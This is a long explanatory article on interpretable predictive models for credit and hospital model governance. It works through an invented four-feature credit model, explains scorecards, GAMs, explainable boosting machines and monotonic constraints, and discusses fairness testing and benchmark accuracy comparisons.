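# Using interpretable models for model governance: checking what drives predictions and whether it matches expert knowledge

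## What is model governance, and what does an interpretable model add to it?

Model governance is the set of rules, roles and records an organisation uses to approve, check, monitor and withdraw its predictive models. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may soon deteriorate. In both settings, a faulty model can do harm for a long time before anyone notices. A person can read an interpretable model directly and see how far each input moves a prediction and in which direction. Such a model can still be inaccurate or unfair, but people who know lending or medicine can check what it has learned from the data and object, even if they don't know machine learning.

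These models use tabular data. Each row is a person, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and each column is a feature, or input, such as the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. A developer takes past rows with known outcomes and fits a formula that predicts the outcome from the features. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual process in lending. The developer draws a sample of old accounts that includes enough defaults (the traditional rule of thumb is 1,500, though some developers use fewer). Credit records can yield hundreds of candidate features, and the developer keeps only the best predictors. The finished model scores each new application, and the lender chooses a cut-off.

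Hospitals do much the same with risk scores. The US government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to predict how inpatients' health would progress or what risks they faced. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, which summarizes the same findings, 80% of hospitals used models from the vendor of their electronic records, and 50% used their own. A hospital that uses a vendor's model has to judge it without having made any of the choices that went into it.

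### Who builds, checks and approves a model

For fifteen years, US banks worked under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance's division of labour is still the easiest introduction to the subject. The agencies identified two main sources of risk. A model may contain an error, introduced at any stage from choosing the data to writing the code, or a sound model may be used for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

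Developers have to check whether the model fulfils its stated purpose. The agencies expected them to show that the data suited that purpose, compare the method with alternatives, and test extreme inputs to find where the model stops working. Users, such as the managers of a loan business, can tell whether results make sense in cases they know. The agencies did not want banks to rely too heavily on users' judgment, because users tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own results and are less likely to dispute an outcome that favours them.

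The main check therefore comes from the validator, a reviewer independent of the developers who must challenge the model and get it changed. The agencies called this "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the right incentive if their bonus depends on the launch date, and lacks influence if the business can overrule their objections. A senior manager or a committee then approves the model, often with limits on its use, and needs to know which weaknesses remain. Internal auditors generally neither build nor validate models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text in April, they judge whether other people's procedures are rigorous and are being followed.

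Hospitals have no equally settled scheme. Three-quarters of them told ASTP that several bodies shared responsibility for evaluating predictive AI, which could mean thorough review or that each body leaves the work to the others. Most hospitals evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and bias, but fewer evaluated most or all of them.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including banks and healthcare firms, and groups the people around a model by role into builders, "breakers" and consumers. Breakers are the physicians, business analysts, product managers and legal auditors who test whether a model behaves sensibly, often without professional knowledge of machine learning. Some builders in heavily regulated industries meet with auditors before any model exists and write a paper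 explaining what each feature means and why using it poses no legal risk. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the study mostly records how builders see their reviewers. The builders described communicating with breakers in terms they could follow as one of their hardest problems, and interpretable models bear directly on it.

### An invented credit model

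Suppose that a lender predicts default from four features:

log-odds of default = −2.0 + f₁(recent missed payment) + f₂(debt-to-income ratio) + f₃(use of credit lines) + f₄(years at address)

Each f is a feature effect, a curve that gives the amount to add to the score at each value of the feature. An additive model's score is a sum of terms like these, each depending on one or two features. The developer has centred the curves here by shifting each one up or down until it averages zero over all applicants, so the baseline of −2.0 is the average score.

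Log-odds are the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of −2.0 means odds of e^−2.0, or 0.135, which is roughly one default for every seven repayments. The probability of default is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.135 / 1.135, or about 12%. A score of zero means even odds, or a 50% probability, and a positive score means default is more likely than repayment. In many commercial credit scores, by contrast, higher numbers mean safer borrowers.

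Applicant A recently missed a payment, and all four terms raise A's score. A feature's contribution is the amount it adds to one person's score, relative to the average over all applicants.

| Term | A's contribution | Odds multiplied by | Log-odds so far | Predicted risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | −2.0 | 12% |
| Recent missed payment | +0.9 | 2.46 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.6 | 1.82 | −0.5 | 38% |
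| Use of credit lines | +0.4 | 1.49 | −0.1 | 48% |
| Years at address | +0.1 | 1.11 | 0.0 | 50% |

The contributions add up to 2.0, which exactly cancels the baseline. The missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds wherever it comes, but its effect in percentage points depends on the order of the rows. It raises the risk by 13 points (from 12% to 25%) if it comes first and by 21 points (from 29% to 50%) if it comes last. Reviewers of additive models therefore usually work on the log-odds scale.

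The 12% is the risk of someone with an average score. This is not quite the lender's average default rate, because averaging scores and averaging probabilities give different results. The +0.9 means that, among past applicants who were alike on the other three features, those with a recent missed payment defaulted more often. It does not measure how much the missed payment itself causes the risk to change.

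### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Anyone who has the four curves can work out A's 50% with a calculator, using the same numbers that the lender's computer adds up. Short decision trees, lists of rules and ordinary logistic regressions can be read the same way. Neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote on the answer) cannot, because their calculations don't separate into a part for each feature.

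For those models a reviewer needs a post-hoc explanation, in which a second method describes the finished model. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide a prediction among the features. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions around one case. Either might give applicant A a list of contributions much like the table above, but the list would be a summary or an approximation of the model, with errors of its own. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME's results varied greatly between runs, depending on the random seed and the choice of features. The same person found that SHAP, a widely used way of computing Shapley values, gave consistent answers but still regarded them as estimates. Others in the study had tried such methods and had similar concerns.

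The boundary between interpretable models and other models is not sharp. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, treat interpretability as a matter of degree and count some complex models as interpretable once the developer has constrained them, for instance by requiring that predicted risk never fall as debt rises. They also recommend using post-hoc methods on readable models, so that each can be used to check the other. Even a model in a readable form can be too large to understand. Few people could keep track of a linear model with hundreds of variables, although all its coefficients are visible.

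### The reviewer's two questions

Once the terms are visible, a reviewer wants to know which features drive the predictions and whether each one behaves as experts expect. The missed payment drives much of applicant A's prediction, contributing 0.9 of the 2.0. To see what drives the model as a whole, the reviewer needs the typical size of each contribution across all applicants. The curves show how each feature behaves. Credit officers would expect risk to rise with debt relative to income and to fall with years at the same address. If the address curve turned upward after twenty years, the reviewer would have to ask whether the lender had enough long-settled applicants to support that part of the curve, or whether the feature was standing in for something else, such as age.

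Practitioners already work in roughly this way. The model builders Hong and colleagues interviewed often judged a model's plausibility by ranking its features. One consultant found the top few "rather banal" and thought the surprises began around the fifth or sixth, which suggests that a reviewer who checks only the top of the list may miss the features that most need explaining. The data scientist who distrusted LIME asked business staff at the start of a project what they thought drove the outcome. When expectations are written down that early, nobody can quietly adjust them to fit the model's curves.

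Satisfactory answers to both questions do not establish that the model is right. Hall and colleagues trained a gradient boosting machine, a model that adds up many small decision trees, on a public set of credit-card records. Shapley values showed that the customer's most recent repayment status dominated the predictions, which would not surprise a credit officer. But when they compared predictions with outcomes, they found that the model often missed defaults among customers who had just paid on time, and often predicted default for customers who had fallen behind and then paid. Repayment status affected the predictions in the expected direction, but the model gave it too much weight. They concluded that one could explain this model but probably should not trust it, and they needed to examine its errors as well as the explanation to show why.

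### Two legal notions of discrimination

A model can also disadvantage a protected group even if every expert approves of it. A protected group is made up of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. US law distinguishes two ways this happens.

Disparate treatment means using a protected characteristic to decide how to treat someone. In a model, this happens when the characteristic is a feature, or when another feature matches it so closely that it acts as a substitute.

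A rule has a disparate impact when it makes no reference to a protected characteristic but produces markedly worse results for a protected group. Whether that is unlawful depends on the field and jurisdiction, and often on whether another model would predict about as well with a smaller disparity.

None of the four features in the invented model is a protected characteristic, so a reviewer can rule out the most obvious form of disparate treatment by reading the list. Disparate impact is harder to rule out. If members of one group move house more often than others, the address term will raise their scores on average. Years at address is then a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about group membership. The curve for that term looks the same either way, so the lender has to compare results between groups to find out.

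### Where the practice came from

Readable credit models are older than the rules for governing them. Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies, and most of the largest US banks used it by the end of the 1970s, as the Federal Reserve told Congress. Before scoring, loan officers made the decisions, often by applying a series of hurdles. An applicant whose debts exceeded some share of income was rejected, regardless of the rest of the file. A scorecard instead gave points for each characteristic and added them, so strength in one characteristic could make up for weakness in another. The invented model also adds up a contribution from each characteristic, but it uses curves instead of points.

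The OCC issued a bulletin on model risk in May 2000 that dealt mainly with validation. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not widen the subject to include development, use and internal controls until 2011. The 2011 guidance gave banks a reason to document how any model reached its results. This was easy for scorecards but much harder for the machine-learning models that followed, and post-hoc explanation methods were developed partly to address that difficulty.

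In June 2019, *Guidelines for Responsible and Human-Centered Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2019) urged developers to use fully transparent models for any system that affects people, and to combine them with post-hoc explanation and tests for disparate impact. Patrick Hall, who worked at the software company H2O.ai, wrote a later version with Navdeep Gill, also of H2O.ai, and Nicholas Schmidt of the firm BLDS. That version made a weaker recommendation, to use highly interpretable models where lives or critical operations are at stake. H2O.ai sold software for building and explaining models, so Hall and Gill had a commercial interest in the subject.

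Hall and colleagues argued for combining readable models, explanation and fairness testing because a bank had to satisfy both documentation guidance and fair-lending law with the same model, while researchers tended to write about the three in separate papers. They insisted that explaining a model does not replace testing it for discrimination. US lenders generally may not use race or sex as a feature, so a reviewer has no contribution from either to examine, and even where the law permits such features, explanations can fail to reveal bias. In their demonstration, a constrained model of credit-card default gave women favourable predictions at 89% of the men's rate, close enough to pass a common rule of thumb. But among customers the model predicted would not default, women defaulted only about 79% as often as men, which suggests the model was too lenient towards men. *A Responsible Machine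 Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* (Gill, Hall and colleagues, 2020) then applied the combined procedure to simulated data and US mortgage records.

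## Which models show how each feature counts, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Binned logistic scorecards, which grew out of the points systems that retailers adopted in the late 1950s, still dominate much of regulated lending, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026). A reviewer can read several newer kinds of machine learning model in much the same way. These models differ in how they represent each feature's effect and in how much control the developer has over its shape.

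### Scorecards and additive models

To build a scorecard, an analyst divides each feature into a few bins and calculates a weight of evidence for each bin, which compares how common the bin is among defaulters and among people who repaid. Suppose 20% of past defaulters had a debt-to-income ratio above 50%, against 8% of people who repaid. The weight of evidence for that bin is ln(0.20 / 0.08), or 0.92. Many lenders put the repayers on top, which reverses the sign. The analyst then fits a logistic regression to these weights, which gives each feature one coefficient. If the coefficient for the debt-to-income ratio is 0.7, being in the top bin adds 0.7 × 0.92 = 0.64 to a person's log-odds of default. Coefficients are usually below one because the other features carry some of the same information.

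The last step turns log-odds into points. A lender that wants every 20 points to double the odds of repayment multiplies the log-odds by 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9. On that scale, applicant A from the invented model loses 26 points for the missed payment, 17 for the debt-to-income ratio, 12 for use of credit lines and 3 for years at address. The total, which anyone can check by hand, is 58 points below the average applicant. The weakness of using bins is that applicants with debt-to-income ratios of 49.9% and 50.1% get different points, while applicants at 51% and 90% get the same.

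A generalized additive model, or GAM, can use smooth curves instead of steps. Its general form is

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Each x is a feature, each f is its feature effect, β₀ is the baseline, and g is a link function that matches the sum to the type of outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is normally the log-odds, so the invented credit model is a GAM with four features.

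Statisticians usually build the curves from splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, and add a penalty for wiggles. One common penalty takes the curve's heights at three neighbouring knots, calculates first − 2 × middle + last, and squares the result. Heights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 lie on a straight line, so their penalty is 0, while heights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 have a penalty of 0.16. The software minimizes the prediction error plus some multiple of the total penalty, so it bends a curve only where the bend reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty term.

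A GAM with only single-feature curves cannot represent one feature changing the effect of another. For example, heavy use of credit lines may matter much more for someone who has just missed a payment. The developer can add a term for that pair of features, and a reviewer can read the term as a heat map.

### The explainable boosting machine

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from thousands of very small decision trees. Microsoft Research developed it and distributes it in the free package InterpretML. The software first bins each numerical feature, as an analyst does for a scorecard, but much more finely. Salvadé and Hillel (2026) tried between 64 and 512 bins per feature when they tuned EBMs for a comparison of additive models in *ParamBoost*.

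At first every curve is flat and everyone gets the same prediction. The software takes one feature, compares the current predictions with what actually happened, and fits a small tree that may split on that feature alone. Each leaf of the tree covers a range of the feature. The correction for a leaf is approximately

correction = Σ(outcome − predicted probability) / Σ(predicted probability × (1 − predicted probability))

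where both sums run over the applicants in the leaf and the outcome is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Suppose the model starts everyone at 12%, and 30% of the applicants with a recent missed payment defaulted. The correction for those applicants is 0.18 / (0.12 × 0.88), or 1.7. The software adds only a small fraction of it, called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the missed-payment curve rises by 0.017 for these applicants.

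The software then updates all the predictions and moves on to the debt-to-income ratio, use of credit lines, years at address, and then back to missed payments. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times, until predictions for a held-back sample stop improving. The small steps matter when two features share a pattern. Steps of a hundredth divide the pattern between the features, whereas full-sized steps would let whichever feature came first absorb it. Because each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for that feature add up to one curve, which the software can store as a table in place of the trees.

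Repeating the fitting procedure on several random subsamples of the data and averaging the curves removes jumps that depend on a few unusual applicants. The spread between runs gives a rough error band around each curve. The average of several additive models is also additive, so the reviewer still has only one curve per feature to read.

The software next holds the single-feature curves fixed and adds pairs of features. Forty features make 780 possible pairs, more than anyone will inspect, so it screens them with a quick test called FAST. For each pair, FAST cuts each feature at one point, which sorts applicants into four groups, and measures how much of the remaining error would disappear if the model added a separate constant for each group. The software keeps the highest-scoring pairs and boosts a table for each, cycling through them as it did with the single features.

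Finally, the software centres each curve by subtracting its average, as in the invented model, and adds that average to the baseline so that predictions stay the same. A pair's table can also contain an effect that belongs to one of its two features. Moving that effect into the feature's own curve makes both the table and the curve easier to interpret.

Feature pairs remain the hardest part of an EBM to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the contours of the tables EBMs learn for pairs are too irregular for practitioners to check against domain knowledge. Koike restricted each pair to a simple, lopsided two-dimensional bell curve. On six benchmarks, this model matched the accuracy of standard GAMs and came close to that of models with unrestricted pairs.

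### Requiring a direction in boosted trees

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used gradient boosting programs that add up the predictions of many small trees. Each tree can split on several features, so the trees can't be combined into one curve per feature. Lenders increasingly use these programs with monotonic constraints, which can require, for example, that predicted default risk never fall as the debt-to-income ratio rises.

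The software enforces the rule while it grows each tree. Whenever it evaluates a possible split on the debt-to-income ratio, it calculates the value for each side and rejects the split if the high-debt side would get the lower value. This is enough for a tree with one split. In a deeper tree, later splits could undo the ordering, so a common method also limits the values they can give. If a split at 40% gives +0.02 below and +0.10 above, the midpoint of 0.06 becomes the maximum for all later values on the low-debt side and the minimum for those on the high-debt side.

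Suppose the next split on the low-debt side separates people with a missed payment and would give them +0.09. The software cuts this to +0.06. Without the limits, a similar split on the high-debt side might give people with a missed payment +0.05, and applicant A's predicted risk would fall as A's debts rose from 39% to 41% of income. With the limits, no tree can lower the score as the ratio rises, so their sum can't either. The guarantee covers every possible applicant, including those with combinations of features that never occurred in the data.

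But the constraint guarantees only the direction of the effect. Raising the debt-to-income ratio from 39% to 41% may raise the score a great deal for applicants with a missed payment and not at all for others, depending on the other features in the same trees. A thousand trees, each six splits deep, can have 64,000 leaves, and no single curve describes how debt affects their combined score. A validator who wants to know the size of the effect still needs a post-hoc explanation such as Shapley values. The guarantee also assumes that the other features stay fixed. A new loan might change both the debt-to-income ratio and the use of credit lines, and if the developer constrained only the first, the total score could still fall.

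Tan shows how a lender can extend the guarantee from features back to the raw data. Lenders usually summarize an applicant's monthly borrowing as averages, maximums or counts of months above a limit. None of these can fall when borrowing in any month rises, so the score from a constrained model that uses only such summaries can't fall either. Tan says lenders may choose to commit to this strict form of the rule, but supervisors don't require it. In Tan's simulations, the scores from tree models went flat when exposures exceeded anything in the training data, because a tree gives the same value to everything past its last split. A monotonic constraint permits this.

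### Neural networks with readable parts

A developer can also restrict a neural network so that a person can read it. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) reviewed several designs they had worked on in the model-risk department of the bank Wells Fargo.

The explainable neural network (ExNN) combines features and then passes each combination through a curve that a small subnetwork has learned. One combination might be 0.8 × debt-to-income ratio + 0.6 × use of credit lines. A reviewer has to understand both the combination and the curve, so training favours combinations of few features, keeps the combinations distinct from one another, and penalizes curves that bend sharply.

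GAMI-Net is closer to an EBM. It has one subnetwork for each feature and one for each selected pair, so it produces the same kinds of curves and heat maps. It drops weak terms, considers a pair only if at least one of its features already has a curve in the model, and keeps the pair's effect separate from the single-feature curves.

Sudjianto and Zhang's third approach does not change the network's structure. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs either zero (off) or a weighted sum of its inputs (on). For any one applicant, the pattern of on and off neurons reduces the network to a linear formula, which a toolkit called Aletheia can extract. Sudjianto and Zhang tried it on 16,000 mortgage records, using a network with two layers of five neurons each. Ten neurons allow at most 1,024 on-off patterns, and training that favours small weights reduces the number that occur. Networks with hundreds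 of neurons can have far more formulas than a reviewer could read, even though each formula is simple.

Sudjianto and Zhang proposed a template for comparing such models. It rates each model on several characteristics, including whether it is additive, how few features it uses, whether its effects are linear, smooth and monotonic, and whether a reviewer can plot them. A model gets four stars for a property it has automatically, three for one a developer can easily impose, two for one a developer can impose roughly, and one for a property it cannot have. The template also covers whether the model blends features together or splits the population into segments. Each model then gets two overall ratings, one for explaining a single prediction and one for understanding the model as a whole.

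| Model | Single prediction | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 4 | 4 |
| GAM | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GAMI-Net | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Explainable neural network | 3 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sparse ReLU network | 4 | 2.5 |

Sudjianto and Zhang rated their own inventions. They gave no formula for the overall scores and did not test whether reviewers could use the models. The individual ratings are more useful than the overall scores. For example, GAMI-Net gets only two stars for monotonicity, so a lender that needs a guarantee that predictions move in only one direction as a feature increases would do better with a constrained tree model, regardless of overall score.

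### What the constraints cost in ParamBoost

Salvadé and Hillel built ParamBoost, published in April 2026, to let developers impose more kinds of expert knowledge on an additive model. It boosts single-split trees, as an EBM can, but it can add part of a polynomial, up to a cubic, over a range of a feature's values, where an EBM adds a constant. Its curves can therefore be smooth instead of rising and falling in small steps like an EBM's.

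ParamBoost avoids jumps by defining each new piece in terms of the distance from the split point. If it splits the debt-to-income ratio at 35, it adds a multiple of (x − 35), (x − 35)² or (x − 35)³. Each of these is zero at 35, so the two sides meet. If the slope and curvature must also be continuous, it splits only the cubic terms and fits the lower-order terms once for the whole range. Under a monotonic constraint, it rejects any update that would give the curve a slope of the wrong sign, and under a convexity constraint, any update that would give it curvature of the wrong sign.

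Salvadé and Hillel compared ParamBoost with six other readable models on 11 public datasets. Six have numerical outcomes, such as house prices and the strength of concrete. Two have yes-or-no outcomes (card fraud and diabetes), and three have several possible outcomes. ParamBoost had a lower error than the EBM on six datasets and a higher error on four, and they tied on one. These results are closer than the paper suggests when it describes ParamBoost as consistently better than other additive models. Both models were much more accurate than straight-line models on some tasks. For concrete strength, the mean squared error was 113 for linear regression, 28.2 for the EBM and 27.8 for ParamBoost. The comparison used EBMs without feature pairs, which may have made them less accurate.

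They measured how much constraints reduced accuracy on one dataset of 81,086 trips in London, where the task was to predict whether someone walked, cycled, took public transport or drove. The table shows the cross-entropy loss, which is larger when a model gives a low probability to the way the person actually travelled. Each row adds a constraint to the ones above it.

| Constraint added | Loss |
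|---|---|
| None | 0.6734 |
| Smooth curves | 0.6749 |
| Each feature affects only its own mode of travel | 0.6744 |
| Required direction | 0.6792 |
| Required curvature | 0.6757 |

All the constraints together raised the loss by 0.0023. Logistic regression had a loss of 0.731 on the same data, so the fully constrained model lost only about 4% of the advantage that flexible curves had over straight lines. Requiring a direction raised the loss the most, and adding the curvature constraint reversed most of that increase. A constraint can lower the loss because it also stops a model from fitting noise in the training data.

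These differences are small and come from a single train-test split, so chance could account for some of them. Some of the constraints were also changed to fit the data. Salvadé and Hillel expected each extra minute of travel to matter less on longer trips, but the data didn't support this for bus and rail, so they required each extra minute to matter more there. A lender whose experts insisted on a rule that the data contradicted could lose considerably more accuracy.

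### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to interpret. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that on tabular data with meaningful features, complex classifiers often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules if the developer has prepared the data well.

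Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But because the team could see what a model was doing, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Correcting these improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models were simple ones with carefully built features. Rudin also cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict about as well. With that many inputs, a 1% error rate in data entry would also put at least one error in most defendants' forms.

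A benchmark with fixed datasets can test the claim that simple and complex models perform about equally on the same data, but not the claim that readable models help people improve the data.

The contrary view is that a lender can use the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared a black box with a spline GAM using AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. The black box reached 0.917 and the GAM 0.900, so the black box put 8.3% of such pairs in the wrong order and the GAM about 10%. The paper then built a new predictor from the black box's explanations to test how much of the black box's behaviour they captured. The gap between the new predictor and the black box was small, and the paper concluded that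 users could keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what a GAM would have shown them.

A small average gap can still hide large errors for some individuals. The research team's code also at one stage read the wrong entry in LIME's output, which reversed every local explanation, and the team had to add an automatic test to guard against this.

### Readable models on recent benchmarks

People usually cite EBMs as evidence that transparent models lose little accuracy. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the common claim that they match leading black boxes such as XGBoost and random forests. The best test of this claim is TabArena, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep up to date. In *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tasks that nobody would need to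 predict. They tried up to 200 random settings for each tunable model, and the EBM's developers supplied the range of settings for theirs.

The first round of results, from 2025, shows how much the answer depends on the task. These are AUCs with each program's default settings.

| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a bank customer leave? | 0.772 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.870 |
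| Will a diabetic patient return to hospital? | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.648 | 0.671 |
| Has a truck component failed? | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Is a molecule biologically active? | 0.789 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Will an employee get access to a resource? | 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.882 |

For bank customers, the EBM closed more than 90% of the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost. It did worse on molecules, which have many measurements that may interact, and on employee access, where most features are codes with very many possible values. On employee access it was less accurate than logistic regression. The EBM scored about 0.01 below CatBoost in the bank and hospital rows, which are the closest to this subject.

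Tabular foundation models have since overtaken all of these. Such a model is trained in advance on huge numbers of datasets, usually synthetic ones. A lender gives it past applications with their outcomes, along with the new applications, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. It has no feature effects to print because it computes each prediction from the whole table of past cases. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese company Bairong's report on its own foundation model, lists TabArena results for 99 methods as of autumn 2026.

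The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. If one method's rating is higher than another's by some gap, it should win on this share of datasets:

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model wins ten times for every loss. On this scale, a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. Predicting loan default or patient deterioration is a classification task, in which the outcome is a category, so the second column is more relevant.

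| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 1,929 |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,389 | 1,391 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,368 | 1,375 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 1,340 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 1,268 |
| EBM, default | 1,192 | 1,245 |
| XGBoost, default | 1,209 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, default | 1,184 | 1,185 |

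With default settings, EBMs perform as well as XGBoost and LightGBM and much better than random forests, but the boosted trees gain much more from tuning. In classification, tuned CatBoost should beat a tuned EBM on about 67% of datasets, and LimiX-2 should beat it on about 98%. Even with default settings, CatBoost beats a tuned EBM. So the common claim about EBMs was fair for untuned models but overstates their performance against tuned ones. XGBoost is also no longer among the leading methods.

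Elo measures how often a method wins, but a lender also needs to know by how much. For this, TabArena reports improvability. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on another foundation model, defines it as the percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a given method's error, averaged over datasets. In Cheng and colleagues' classification results, it is 22.7% for a tuned EBM, 19.2% for tuned CatBoost and 4.1% for LimiX-2. By this measure, an EBM is slightly less accurate than boosted trees, and both are much less accurate than a foundation model. If a credit model with an AUC of 0.80 matched the EBM average, the best method would reach about 0.845. The average covers very different tasks, though, so an individual lender's figure could be far from it.

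### Why a lender's own result may differ

TabArena leaves out two things that matter in lending. Erickson and colleagues did not let anyone build better features for a dataset, which Rudin expects would help a readable model narrow the accuracy gap. They also excluded tasks in which the data change over time, whereas a lender always uses past borrowers to predict future ones. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, does include data split by time, but none of the 41 methods Cheng and colleagues list for it is an EBM.

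In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) examined how well an additive model predicts unfamiliar cases. On 300 ordinary datasets, their untuned spline GAM with feature pairs ranked 11th of 29 methods for numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 for classification. They then removed a block of cases from the middle of each of 40 numerical datasets, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing block. They kept the 22 datasets on which the comparison would be informative.

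They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. The GAM's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets, and the average fall was 0.25 smaller. Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, contribute more than half of that average difference, so the typical benefit is much smaller. The test included no yes-or-no outcomes. Their model also uses every possible pair of features, which would mean 780 heat maps for a lender with 40 features. The pairs add some accuracy but make the model harder to read, and readability would be the reason to choose it.

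*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither kind of model was consistently more accurate. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows and features, though their advantage shrank in later studies. Most of the networks reviewed are older than the foundation models now at the top of TabArena.

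Some of the largest accuracy gaps in lending studies come from comparing a black box with the simplest readable model. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.792 for a neural network and 0.734 for logistic regression on 20,000 loan applications, but the study did not try an EBM or any other model that shows each feature's effect as a curve. In the TabArena bank data, an EBM closed most of a larger gap.

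A lender can measure the loss in accuracy by comparing a readable model with a black box on its own applications. Rudin accepts black boxes as a baseline that shows how accurate a readable model might become. A foundation model makes the comparison quick because it needs no training on the lender's data. If the readable model is much less accurate, the developer can look for a missing pair of features or a badly constructed feature before concluding that the loss is due to transparency.

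## Which features drive the predictions, and how firm is the answer?

The usual way to rank the features of an additive model is by how far each one typically moves the score. Suppose that a quarter of the invented lender's past applicants had recently missed a payment. Their contribution is +0.9, like applicant A's, and because the curve averages zero, everyone else's is −0.3. Ignoring the signs, the average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. This is the mean absolute contribution, which EBMs also use as their measure of importance. For a centred curve f and N applicants, it is

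importance = (|f(x₁)| + |f(x₂)| + … + |f(x_N)|) / N

where x₁ to x_N are the applicants' values of that one feature. The invented model gives these results (the shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding):

| Feature | Mean absolute contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | 0.45 | 37% |
| Use of credit lines | 0.35 | 29% |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.30 | 25% |
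| Years at address | 0.12 | 10% |

The ranking describes applicants in general and may not hold for a particular applicant. For applicant A, debt-to-income ratio contributed 0.6 and use of credit lines contributed 0.4, the reverse of their order in the table.

Another measure is the curve's range, the difference between its highest and lowest points, which is 1.2 for the missed payment. Range can identify features that have a large effect on the predictions for a few applicants. For example, a curve that was flat except for a rise of 1.0 affecting 1% of applicants would have a range of 1.0, nearly as large as the missed payment's. Its mean absolute contribution would be only 0.02.

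Neither measure uses the actual outcomes, so a feature can rank high on both without making the predictions more accurate. To measure its effect on accuracy, a reviewer can shuffle the feature, giving each applicant someone else's value at random, and see how far the AUC falls. However, shuffling creates improbable applicants, such as people with tiny debts and fully used credit lines. Alternatively, the developer can remove the feature and retrain the model. But the remaining features may then make up for the missing one, so two features that carry the same information can each look useless.

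An average loss of accuracy can also hide a larger loss for a small group. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained an EBM to predict reoffending from the records of Florida defendants whom COMPAS had scored. When they removed race, the overall prediction loss rose by 0.1%, but the loss for Asian defendants rose by 6%. There were only 31 Asian defendants, so chance may explain much of this difference.

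### When Shapley values give the same answer

To calculate a Shapley value, the software starts with the average prediction for past applicants and replaces their features with applicant A's, one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the average prediction when it is replaced. Because the credit may depend on the order, the software averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

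In an additive model without pairs, the order makes no difference. Switching to A's missed payment changes the average score by

f₁(A's value) − average of f₁

regardless of which other features have already changed. The average of a centred curve is zero, so A's Shapley values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, exactly the contributions in the model. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that this holds however strongly the features depend on one another.

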